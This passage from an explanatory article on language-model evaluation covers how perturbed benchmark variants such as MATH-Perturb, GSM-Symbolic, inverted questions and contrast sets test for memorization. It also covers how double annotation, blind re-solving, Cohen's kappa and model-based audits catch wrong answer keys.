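- **Remainder 2.** With *n* = 3*k* + 2, the left side is ⌊(12*k* + 4)/9⌋, which is 1 when *k* is 1 and 3 when *k* is 2. It never equals 2.

The correct answer is therefore 10. Huang and colleagues report that o1-mini did this harder mathematics correctly but gave "10 and 13" as its final answer. It gave all the solutions, as the seed question had asked, although the seed question was not in its prompt. In 20 repeated runs, it was right 15 times and made this same mistake the other five times, which makes a random slip less likely. But mathematics problems often ask for all solutions, so the habit may not come from this seed question.

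Both examples also show that the line between simple and hard perturbations depends on judgement. The exact steps that solve each seed question no longer work, but the variants are still closely related to the originals. A solver can get 1/36 from the old answer of 1/12 by noticing that the second presenter is in the middle one time in three. The floor-function variant needs the same division into cases by remainder, with three cases instead of two.

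In 20 cases, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard variant but failed both the seed question and the simple variant. Huang and colleagues inspected such cases and concluded that the annotators' sense of difficulty did not always match the models' abilities. Luck probably contributed too, since a model that solves a problem half the time can easily fail the easier versions once and pass the harder one.

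### Counting and reading the errors

The share of errors on the hard variants that matched the original problem's answer was highest for three of the strongest models. It was 9 of 60 errors for o1-mini (15%), 10 of 61 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (16%) and 13 of 92 for Gemini 2.0 Flash (14%). The share was below 10% for every other model.

These models have higher original-answer rates partly because they make fewer errors of other kinds. Out of all 279 problems, o1-mini gave the old answer on 3.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 3.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo gave it more often, on 4.7% and 6.1%, even though their original-answer rates are lower. Old answers also explain little of the fall in scores. If o1-mini had correctly solved the nine problems where it gave the old answer, its accuracy on the hard variants would have been 81.7%, still 13 points below its accuracy on the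 simple ones.

Huang and colleagues then checked whether models that gave an old answer were also repeating old text. They compared each such response with the same model's response to the seed question and found only one identical pair, from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. This comparison could miss text copied from elsewhere because it doesn't check the models' training data.

The original-answer rate also excludes errors like o1-mini's "10 and 13", which doesn't match the seed question's answer of 5. To find such errors, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, which they defined broadly enough to include ignoring a changed condition or applying an old technique without checking that it still worked. The rest included arithmetic slips, unjustified claims,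 missed cases and gaps in knowledge.

If those shares held for all the problems on which each model failed only the hard variant, memorization in this sense would account for about 22 of o1-mini's 56 errors and 29 of Claude's 115, or roughly half of each model's drop from simple to hard variants. But the shares are based on only eight errors attributed to memorization for o1-mini and five for Claude. The 95% confidence intervals are about 22% to 61% for o1-mini and 11% to 47% for Claude, and they do not account for mistakes in judging what caused an error.

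Huang and colleagues expect memorization to become the next bottleneck because stronger models make fewer errors of other kinds. The difference between 40% and 25% fits that prediction but supports it only weakly, because the samples are so small.

### Showing the model the original solution

Huang and colleagues also tested models on the variants with the seed question and its worked solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple variants, where the same steps work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 58.4% to 83.2% and GPT-4o from 62.0% to 77.1%, while o1-mini stayed at 95.0%.

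On the hard variants, the solution could help by supplying relevant mathematics or mislead by suggesting steps that no longer work. To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues counted the problems that each model newly got right and those that it newly got wrong:

| Model | Hard variants, no solution shown | Hard variants, seed solution shown | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
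| o1-mini | 78.5% | 78.5% | 24 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.1% | 79.2% | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 43.0% | 41 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.7% | 49.5% | 57 | 27 |

MATH-Perturb attributes the newly wrong answers to the misleading effect, and concludes that showing a model the original solution can make it rely more on old methods. The number of newly wrong answers probably overstates this effect, because a model's answers change between runs anyway. For example, o1-mini solved the floor-function problem in 15 of 20 attempts. At that rate, it would get the problem right in one run and wrong in the next about 19% of the time, even with no solution in the prompt. Separating the two effects would require counting how many answers change when the prompt stays the same.

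Providing the original solution raised accuracy on the hard variants for 12 of the 18 models, left it unchanged for three, and lowered it for three small models specialised in mathematics. The original solution also worked better than a random worked example from the same subject for 14 of the 15 models that Huang and colleagues compared this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 49.5% with the original solution and 40.9% with a random example.

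Huang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that further training on a narrow range of problems would make models worse at hard perturbations, reasoning that an example in the prompt acts like a small amount of training. They did not train any models to test this hypothesis.

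## Which edits change the answer, and which need an expert?

A program can put new numbers into a school-maths problem and compute the new answer. Changing a competition problem so that its usual method fails requires someone who understands why the method works. The table uses the pens question to show five kinds of edit, roughly in order of how much judgement they require. In the seed question, a pack of 3 pens costs £2, so 12 pens cost £8.

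| Edit | What changes | Correct answer | Shortcut that could still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | A pack holds 4 pens | £6 | Repeating the old method |
| Inversion | 12 pens cost £8 and a pack costs £2. How many pens are in a pack? | 3 | Recalling the 3 from the seed question |
| Option replacement | The options are £4, £6, £10 and "none of the others" | None of the others | Noticing that the remembered answer is missing |
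| One condition changed | The shop takes £3 off the bill | £5 | Repeating the old method and adding a step |
| Method changed | Every pack after the third is half price | £7 | Recalling the new method from another question |

All five edits stop a model from scoring by reciting £8, but each leaves some other shortcut open.

### New numbers in a template

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school-maths word problems, into templates with blanks in place of the names and numbers. An annotator sets a range for each blank and any conditions on the values, such as requiring a total to divide evenly so that the answer is a whole number. A program then fills the blanks and works out the answer. The team generated 50 versions of each question. They confirmed that the original numbers gave the original answer, read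 ten versions from every template, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

The reasoning steps stay the same, so this edit tests for memorized answers but not for memorized methods. The strongest models' scores hardly changed: GPT-4o got 95.0% on the 100 original questions and averaged 94.9% on the new versions, while o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. Some smaller models dropped more. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%.

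Contamination is one possible explanation for the falls, but the new numbers also made the questions slightly harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the ranges for these numbers close to the original values, widening them a little to get enough versions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the new numbers were systematically larger. They retested 20 of the models with an analysis that allowed for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change, and the size of the numbers explained it in four of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under some statistical assumptions, but disagree with those assumptions.

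*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B et al., 2024) built Functional-MATH in a similar way, by rewriting 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions by hand as short programs. These include every problem that the paper's models had solved. One problem asks for the probability that the two Es in "SIXTEEN" are not next to each other after a random shuffle. The answer is 5/7, and for any word of *n* letters with two Es it is (*n* − 2)/*n*. The program generates a word of 6 to 16 letters. If the new word also has seven letters, the answer is still 5/7, so a template needs an extra check to satisfy the changed-answer rule.

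Functional-MATH counts a problem as solved only if a model solves the original and all three new versions of it. GPT-4 solved 1,299 original problems but only 541 by this measure. That 58% fall was the smallest of any model tested. Even 541 is an overcount, because 239 of those problems had no numbers that could sensibly vary, so their "new" versions were copies.

Such a strict measure produces a gap even without memorization. A model with an independent 70% chance of solving each version would get all four right only 24% of the time, a relative fall of 66%. With only one new version, the fall would be 30%. Srivastava and colleagues found that the gap was already close to its final size after one new version, so random slips are unlikely to explain most of it.

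Harder arithmetic may explain more. The prompts did not ask for written working, and some templates allowed much larger numbers. In one problem, two spinners have single-digit labels, and the solver must find the probability that the product of two spins is a two-digit even number. The program can replace these labels with five-digit ones. It can also add labels to the first spinner while the text still describes four sections. GPT-4 replied "no solution" to all three new versions, which Srivastava and colleagues take as a sign that its correct answer to the original was spurious. But the new versions may have been much harder than the original, or self-contradictory.

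### Turning the question round

Inversion turns a number given in the problem into the unknown and supplies the original answer as a fact. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A program hides one number and adds the original answer, then Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrites the result as a natural question. The hidden number is the new answer, so nobody has to solve the new question to write the key.

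The rewritten question may still have several answers or give the hidden number away. The program therefore also has Gemini try to solve it, and keeps the question only if Gemini's answer matches the hidden number. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, this discards some valid questions that Gemini gets wrong, and these are likely to be the hard ones.

Inverting a question tests more than changing its numbers, because a model can't follow a memorized solution in its usual order. But inversion doesn't consistently make questions harder or easier. Of 20 open models, 15 scored lower on inverted GSM8K questions than on the originals, while 12 scored higher on inverted questions from MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems. One model's lower score on one inverted benchmark is therefore weak evidence of memorization.

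Inversion also makes both answers available to the model. It can fill in the new answer if it has memorized the seed question, where that number appears, or copy the old answer from the new question. Zhao and colleagues found that 1.4% of answers to the inverted GSM8K questions, and 2.9% for MATH-500, matched the original answer. The rate was 5.7% for a cruder version of the GSM8K questions that kept the original question alongside the new one, which suggests that confusion about what to answer contributes to these matches. Zhao and colleagues describe their evidence of memorization as suggestive rather than conclusive.

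### Removing the correct option

An editor can change the options in a multiple-choice test without changing the question. *None of the Others* (2025) proposes replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model that has linked the question to the wording of its original answer can no longer choose that wording, and has to rule out the remaining options. In ordinary tests this phrase is usually a wrong option, so a model that relies on such associations may avoid it and score below chance. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, use the label "No Answer" to test whether a model can recognise that no option is right.

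A program can make this edit without reading the question. However, a model that has memorized the old answer may pick the new one because the old one is missing, without ruling out the other options. If the edit applies to every question, a model that always picks the new option scores 100%, so the test also needs questions where an ordinary option is correct. The edit requires judgement when a question asks for the best of several options, as many medical questions do, because the second best may be a defensible answer once the best is removed.

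### Contrast sets

To change a condition, an editor must know which words determine the answer. In one sentence from MATRES, a benchmark about the order of events, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events. Edits of this kind make up most of the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues published in 2020.

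Each contrast set starts from one test question, the pivot. Call the pivot *x* and its correct label *y*, and let *d*(*x*, *x*′) be the distance between the pivot and another question *x*′. The pivot's neighbourhood contains every question within a small distance *ε*, with its correct label:

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < *ε*}

A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, typically chosen so that *y*′ differs from *y*. Gardner and colleagues let experts decide which questions are close enough and which to include, rather than computing *d* or choosing a value for *ε*.

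The definition comes from a geometric picture in which every possible question is a point on a map, and a border separates the questions labelled "true" from those labelled "false". A model that exploits writers' habits can put the border in the wrong place and still score well, because the test has few questions in the areas where the model is wrong. Two similar questions with different labels lie on opposite sides of the correct border, so they test whether the model's border also runs between them.

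Before editing, the experts list the phenomena the benchmark should cover. For grammar, the list might include which word a phrase attaches to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words describe the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they describe the spaghetti. The experts then sample pivots from the test set and edit them according to the list. The list limits the edits to the abilities the test was meant to measure, and it lets researchers sort a model's errors by type without inventing categories afterwards.

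For DROP, the benchmark of counting and arithmetic questions, the editors added reasoning steps, reversed meanings (such as changing "shortest" to "longest") and changed the order of events. The model's F1 score, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers, was 67.5 on questions with added steps and 47.3 on those with reordered events.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's authors write its contrast sets. These authors know best what the dataset was meant to test, and this knowledge is hard to pass on to crowd workers. Ideally, the dataset's authors publish the contrast sets with it, before existing models can influence the choice of edits.

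They also advise against running a model while writing the edits. An editor who sees its answers may start to favour questions that this model gets wrong, and the test would then reflect that model's quirks. They accept trying a model on a few early edits to decide which phenomena to focus on. Contrast sets differ from adversarial examples, which alter a question so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer doesn't.

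### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues measured accuracy and contrast consistency, which is the percentage of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the pivot. For each dataset, they tested one of the leading models of 2020, trained specifically for that task. Today's models are far stronger.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited questions | Consistency |
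|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Label a film review positive or negative | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Put two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Attach a phrase to the right word | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Count and calculate from a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
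| Quoref | Work out who or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a stated cause and effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judge how often or how long things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the datasets use different scoring rules and their contrast sets differ in size. A model has to get two items right to complete an IMDb set and about six, on average, to complete a BoolQ set.

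Consistency, meaning how often a model gets both versions of an item right, can reveal a fixed preference that accuracy alone would hide. In the grammar test, the model was right on 64.7% of the original attachments and 46.0% of the edited ones. If its success on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460), but it did so only 17.3% of the time. A model that always attaches "with" to the same word gets one version right and the other wrong. Gardner and colleagues conclude that this model almost never changed its choice in response to the words that followed.

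Scores might also have fallen because the edited questions were harder or badly written. To test this, the researchers answered at least 100 original questions and an edited version of each on four datasets. None of them answered questions they had written.

| Dataset | Fall for people (points) | Fall for the model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 3.0 | 15.2 |
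| Quoref | 6.8 | 15.1 |

For three of the datasets, people did almost as well on the edited questions as on the originals. On Quoref, extra difficulty or faulty edits could account for nearly half of the fall in the model's score. The human check did not cover DROP, where the score fell most and some edits deliberately added reasoning steps.

A high score on contrast sets would not have proved that a model had the intended ability. Each set includes only a few of the many possible questions near its pivot, and a model can answer those correctly but get others wrong. An error shows that the model's boundary between answers is in the wrong place, but correct answers show only that the boundary is right at the points tested. Gardner and colleagues note that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

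### Small edits and large ones

An edit must be large enough to change the answer but small enough to preserve the rest of the question, which Chen and Palmer (2022) call a "delicate balance" in *Contrast Sets for Stativity of English Verbs in Context*. Their task is to decide whether a verb describes an action or a state. They changed "Mary ran the Buenos Aires Marathon", an action, to "Mary was a participant in the Buenos Aires Marathon", a state. On nearly 300 such pairs, a model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 52.7%. But some of the edited sentences are awkward, such as one in which blackjack players add up cards "to get less than or equal to 21", and this may have contributed to the fall.

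Very small edits carry a different risk, because a reader who knows the original question may take one changed word for a typing error and answer the original instead. Zhao and colleagues describe a model that worked out the correct answer to an inverted question, −1, but rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative, and gave the original answer, 20. They suggest that memorization may be behind such cases. The model may also have suspected that the question was faulty, which would have been reasonable given the negative answer.

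Larger edits are harder to overlook, but they usually add work. Mirzadeh and colleagues show this with a question about a 60-minute phone call:

| Conditions | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes | 10 × $0.60 + 50 × $0.50 | $31 |
| The price also falls to $0.30 after 25 minutes | 10 × $0.60 + 15 × $0.50 + 35 × $0.30 | $24 |
| There is also 25% off bills over $10 | $24 × 0.75 | $18 |

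Across all the templates, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.9% with one added condition and to 88.0% with two. Gemma 2 9B's fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one and to 41.8% with two. Each new condition changes the answer, but it also gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

The conflict is greatest when the edit changes the method needed, as in MATH-Perturb's hard variants. The editor has to find a small change that makes the old method fail, then solve what is effectively a new problem. If the new problem's method is standard elsewhere, a model can recall that method instead.

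### Leaving the edit to a program

Gardner and colleagues thought that automatic rules would be good at paraphrasing but bad at changing labels. A program usually has to be able to do the task itself to detect that an edit has changed the correct label.

*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, by Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), uses a detailed computer grammar of English to edit sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI, two similar benchmarks of entailment and contradiction. The program parses a sentence, applies a rule and generates the new wording. One rule puts the first sentence in the future tense and the second in the past, then changes the label to "neutral" because events at different times rarely affect each other. But "Alice will be eating" still contradicts "Alice died".

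Three experts checked 100 sentence pairs that a program had edited and labeled. They agreed with the program's label for 92% of the edits meant to preserve the label but only 76% of those meant to change it. The program could transform only about a fifth of the original sentence pairs.

Rules like these can create new shortcuts. RoBERTa-large, a leading model of the time, scored 93% on the original MNLI pairs chosen for the tense rule and 5% after the edit. When Li and colleagues trained it on other pairs edited by their rules, it scored 99%. Since the experts rejected about a quarter of the label-changing program's answers, this score suggests the model had learned the rule rather than the meaning. All of the label-changing rules gave the answer "neutral", so a model only had to spot the mismatched tenses or the added "may".

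Templates avoid the labelling problem because a person supplies the solution as code, and inversion avoids it because the answer comes first. Both work best for problems with numbers. Srivastava and colleagues consider tests of common sense, world knowledge and reading comprehension poor candidates for their method.

Language models can now write much freer edits, and they can solve most of the school-maths questions they write. The objection from 2020 is therefore weaker for easy questions, but it still applies to questions meant to be hard for the best models. Even in school maths, a model-written edit may not mean what its designer intended.

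*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) examined edits meant to leave the answer unchanged. Mirzadeh and colleagues had added irrelevant remarks to their questions, such as a note that five of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. The original questions were not public, so the 2026 study used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar remarks for 945 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the new remarks (12%) to be irrelevant. One rejected remark said that a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could well change his total.

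With all the remarks included, the study found drops in score about as large as the original ones. On the 117 remarks that passed the audit, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models lost at most 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no loss. A model auditor may tend to approve remarks that models handle well, which would by itself shrink the drops. Judgements also varied by auditor, with Claude Opus accepting 36% of the same remarks, three times as many as GPT-5.5.

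## How do double annotation and independent checking catch wrong answers?

A seed question's key has often been in use for years, so many people have solved the question and some would have reported a wrong answer. A variant's key is new, and sometimes only its author has worked it out. If the author made a mistake, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the result looks exactly like a failure to handle the edit.

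In the half-price version of the pens question, the right answer is £7. An annotator who counts the third pack as half price too would put £6 in the key, and a model that answered £7 would appear to have been fooled.

Suppose 4% of variant keys and 1% of seed keys are wrong. A model that always answers correctly scores 99% on the seed questions and 96% on the variants, so its score drops 3 points even though it made no mistakes. A model that can solve only half of the questions loses about 1.5 points, because it would have missed half of the wrongly keyed questions anyway. The false drop is therefore largest for the best models. With these error rates, it would be about 2 points for GPT-4o on MATH-Perturb, a large part of the 5.0 points it lost on the simple variants. Wrong keys would explain little of o1-mini's 15.8-point drop on the hard variants.

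In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked and repaired Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. On items where the original question or key was wrong, the accuracy of eight leading models rose by an average of 30 to 40 percentage points after the repairs. The repairers had models' answers among their evidence, which may have biased some new keys towards the answers models tend to give.

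### Four ways to check a key

| Procedure | What the checker sees | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | Their own question and working | The author's own misunderstanding |
| Review with the key in view | The question and the proposed answer, often with a solution | A plausible mistake in the solution |
| Blind re-solving | The question alone | A mistake that both people make |
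| Adjudication | The question and the conflicting answers | Any error on which the annotators agreed |

Reviewers who can see the answer key work quickly and can criticise the reasoning as well as the answer. In *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level science tasks, independent experts read every question with its answer and explanation. A question was dropped if they could not reach a consensus with its writer.

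Showing checkers the proposed answer weakens the check, because accepting an answer takes less effort than finding one. For *MHQA* (2025), a set of mental-health questions, two psychologists saw each proposed answer and could either agree or give their own. They agreed with 97.0% and 97.9% of the answers. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, experts who had to answer before seeing the key matched it only 65% of the time. GPQA is much harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the key, but 97% agreement would be stronger evidence that the MHQA answers are correct if the psychologists had answered first.

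Answering the questions again without seeing the key takes as long as sitting the test, so some teams do it only for a sample. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with annotated errors, describes a check on TheoremQA, a benchmark of university-level problems. A validator answered 20 random questions and matched the key on 19. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 75%.

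*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark of factual questions, had two people review each web-based answer and a third, more experienced auditor settle any disagreement. The audit corrected 5% of the answers, and a further step changed another 2%, so one round had not found everything.

Teams often combine these procedures. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts screen each question, ran several models on it eight times, and then had their own experts decide. To repair a faulty question, two expert teams first proposed corrections separately. Huang and colleagues combined self-checking with validation by an independent annotator, which could mean that the annotator either reviewed the answer or solved the question again.

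### What a blind check catches

Suppose that authors get 8% of their answers wrong and that an independent solver gets 10% wrong. When the author is wrong, the solver gives the same wrong answer 5% of the time. For 1,000 variants, the outcomes are:

| Author | Solver | Variants | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 828 | The key stands and is correct |
| Right | Wrong | 92 | Adjudication |
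| Wrong | Gives the same wrong answer | 4 | The key stands and is wrong |
| Wrong | Gives any other answer | 76 | Adjudication |

Only 0.4% of the keys are wrong and undetected, compared with 8% before the check. In return, 168 variants (16.8%) go to adjudication.

The author was right in more than half of those disputes, so automatically siding with the solver would be a mistake. An adjudicator who decides 5% of the disputes wrongly leaves about eight more wrong keys, twice as many as slipped through unnoticed. If the solver also gets 10% of the author's mistaken questions wrong, neither answer is right in four disputes, and an adjudicator who can only choose between the two will get all four wrong.

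A team can avoid adjudication by discarding every disputed variant. That leaves 832 variants, four of which have wrong keys, an error rate of about 0.5%. But it also removes 92 variants with correct keys, which are likely to be harder than average because a competent solver got them wrong.

### When two people make the same mistake

The result depends heavily on the solver repeating the author's wrong answer only 5% of the time. If the solver repeats it half the time, 40 wrong keys in 1,000 go undetected, which is the same 4% error rate that produced the false drop. The number of disputes falls from 168 to 132, if the solver's error rate on the author's correct answers stays at 10%. Agreement between the annotators rises from 83.2% to 86.8% of the variants, so the team looks more reliable even though it misses ten times as many wrong keys.

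Experts can make the same mistake because they share a background. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that domain experts are the least likely to spell out their assumptions, because they take them for granted. A second expert from the same field may fill in the missing assumption without noticing that the question never states it. The two experts then agree, and a model that makes a different, equally reasonable assumption is marked wrong.

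Edited questions add another cause of shared mistakes, since both annotators may know the seed question. In the round-table problem from MATH-Perturb, a person who remembers that the probability of three people sitting together is 1/12 could easily overlook the new condition about their order, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The changed-answer rule helps here because a key of 1/12 would match the seed answer. It doesn't catch a shared mistake that gives a new number, such as £6 for the pens.

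Answer options also make accidental agreement more likely. A solver who guesses among four options matches a wrong key a quarter of the time, and two solvers who guess independently both match it one time in 16. Such coincidences are rare for questions with numerical answers.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Annotators often have to sort questions into a few categories, such as valid and invalid. If nearly all the questions are valid, two annotators who pay little attention will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. With *p*ₒ as the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ as the rate expected by chance,

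κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators judge 100 questions:

| | Second annotator: valid | Second annotator: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: valid** | 85 | 5 |
| **First annotator: invalid** | 5 | 5 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 questions, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each calls 90% of the questions valid. If they did so independently, they would both say "valid" for 81% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "invalid" for 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

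The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the annotation was meant to find faulty questions and both annotators rejected only five of the 15 that either rejected. If they had agreed that 45 questions were valid and 45 were invalid, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Two comparisons can have similar kappas but very different raw agreement, so a reader needs both numbers. *FindTheFlaws* reports 53.6% agreement, with a kappa of 0.418, between a set of medical judgements it had labelled reliable and the judgements of outside clinicians. These figures imply chance agreement of only about 20%, which is expected when there are more than two possible answers. When an answer can be any number, chance agreement is close to zero, so kappa adds little to raw agreement.

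Kappa measures only agreement and is calculated without the correct answer, so two annotators who both accept £6 for the pens agree perfectly. In *The Riddle Riddle*, two people independently marked the answers of the study's 100 human participants, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 for whether an answer was correct, and settled their disagreements by discussion. While marking, the researchers found that some riddles had a logically valid answer missing from the key, and they accepted those answers in their main results. If they had kept to the original key, the markers could have agreed just as well while rejecting valid answers.

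### How experts wrote and checked GPQA

The makers of GPQA wrote new questions instead of editing old ones, but their checks show what blind re-solving involves when few people can answer a question at all. The benchmark has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses it to test models. Each question went through these steps:

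1. An expert wrote the question, the options and an explanation of the answer.
2. Another expert in the same field answered it without knowing the key, then saw the writer's answer and commented on the question.
3. The writer revised the question.
4. A second expert validator answered the revised version and commented in the same way.
5. Three skilled people from outside the field tried to answer it, with unrestricted use of the web.

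Writing a question took roughly half an hour, and each expert validation took about 15 minutes. The experts earned about $100 an hour. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a study of what models and people cost per correct answer, reports the same rate. The outsiders could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, but they got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

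The outsiders' attempts show whether a question's answer is hard to look up, and the experts' attempts show whether specialists agree on that answer. Expert validators chose the keyed answer 65% of the time across all submitted questions, so up to 35% of the questions might have been faulty.

That is an upper limit, because specialists also make mistakes on sound questions. GPQA reports a review of all the validators' comments, which found that in about a quarter of the cases where a validator had disagreed with the key, the validator admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate by about 9 points (a quarter of 35), from 65% to 74%. The adjusted rate is less independent than the blind answers, because the validators admitted their mistakes after reading the writer's explanation, and a convincing explanation can be wrong.

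GPQA had no adjudicator for the remaining disputes and instead selected the better-supported questions. The strictest selection, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions. Both expert validators had to give the keyed answer to each question, though one was enough if the other had made a clear mistake. Most of the outsiders also had to answer it incorrectly.

Two matching answers do not prove a key correct, because a validator can choose the keyed option for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* cites an estimate that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's answers are correct. The upper figure assumes that validators never agreed with a wrong key by mistake, and the lower assumes that the way Diamond's questions were selected did not raise the share of correct answers. *FindTheFlaws* hired its own experts to work with Diamond and dropped the questions they considered wrong or impossible to decide.

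A question can also have a fault that doesn't stop experts from finding the intended answer. One GPQA physics question applied a mathematical description to a quantum state, when the description belongs to the process acting on the state. The first expert validator blamed their own careless mistake and praised the question. The second pointed out the wrong wording, but the only round of revision came before this check, so the wording stayed. An expert could still pick the intended option by ruling out the others.

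### Models as auditors

Models can now answer many questions that only specialists could answer a few years ago, and they can check thousands of answer keys cheaply. But it is hard to tell how well they check. That requires a reliable list of a benchmark's faults, and Wang and colleagues point out that the people who could produce one are usually the benchmark's authors, who overlooked those faults the first time.

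Wang and colleagues built a system in which a model reads a benchmark's questions, files and marking code and reports faults. They tested it by comparing its reports with fixes that other people had made independently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of computer tasks, had proposed fixes for 21 separate faults beyond routine maintenance. The system found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. Of its 24 reports on those tasks, 58% matched a fault on the maintainers' list. Some of the others may have been real faults that the maintainers missed, so the system's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is at least 58%.

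High precision in finding invalid questions can be weak evidence that a checker finds wrong keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 questions of GSM8K, together with their keys and several models' answers. Human inspection found about 30 of the questions invalid, and o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision. But 93.3% of the invalid questions had grading problems, such as a marking program that fails to recognise a correct answer. Only one (3.3%) had a wrong key.

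Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used item response theory to look for wrong keys without asking any model to judge them. This statistical method from educational testing estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If strong test-takers miss a question that weak ones get right, the key may be wrong. Land applied the method to 114 models on seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious keys were wrong. The method depends on models disagreeing with the key in an unusual way, so it is likely to miss an error that nearly all of them share.

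People can then examine what the models flag. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), published the next month, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

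### Reviewing only the questions a model fails

Reviewers can start with the questions on which a strong model and the key disagree, because most wrong keys should be among them. Huang and colleagues used o1-mini in this way. A review that stops there corrects the errors that lowered this model's score but misses those where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

Suppose again that 4% of the keys are wrong. Model A makes the same mistake as the key on a quarter of these questions, or 1% of the test, and answers everything else correctly. Model B answers every question correctly. A team then reviews and corrects every question that A appears to fail:

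| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 99% | 100% |
| Score before the review | 97% | 96% |
| Score after the review | 100% | 99% |

Both scores rise by 3 points, and the better model remains in second place. The team has no reason to recheck the last 1% of the questions, because A now has a perfect score.

A model can share many more of the key's errors. Land found that one leading reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels his method detected, compared with 38% for similar models. He considers this consistent with contamination or training aimed too closely at the benchmark. Reviewing only the items where that model disagreed with the key would have missed that 78%.

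Corrections from testing a new model can have the same bias. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that testing GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath revealed faults in two problems. Epoch AI fixed them and gave five versions of OpenAI's models credit they had been denied. The corrections were right, but a faulty key that happened to match those models' answers would have attracted no attention.

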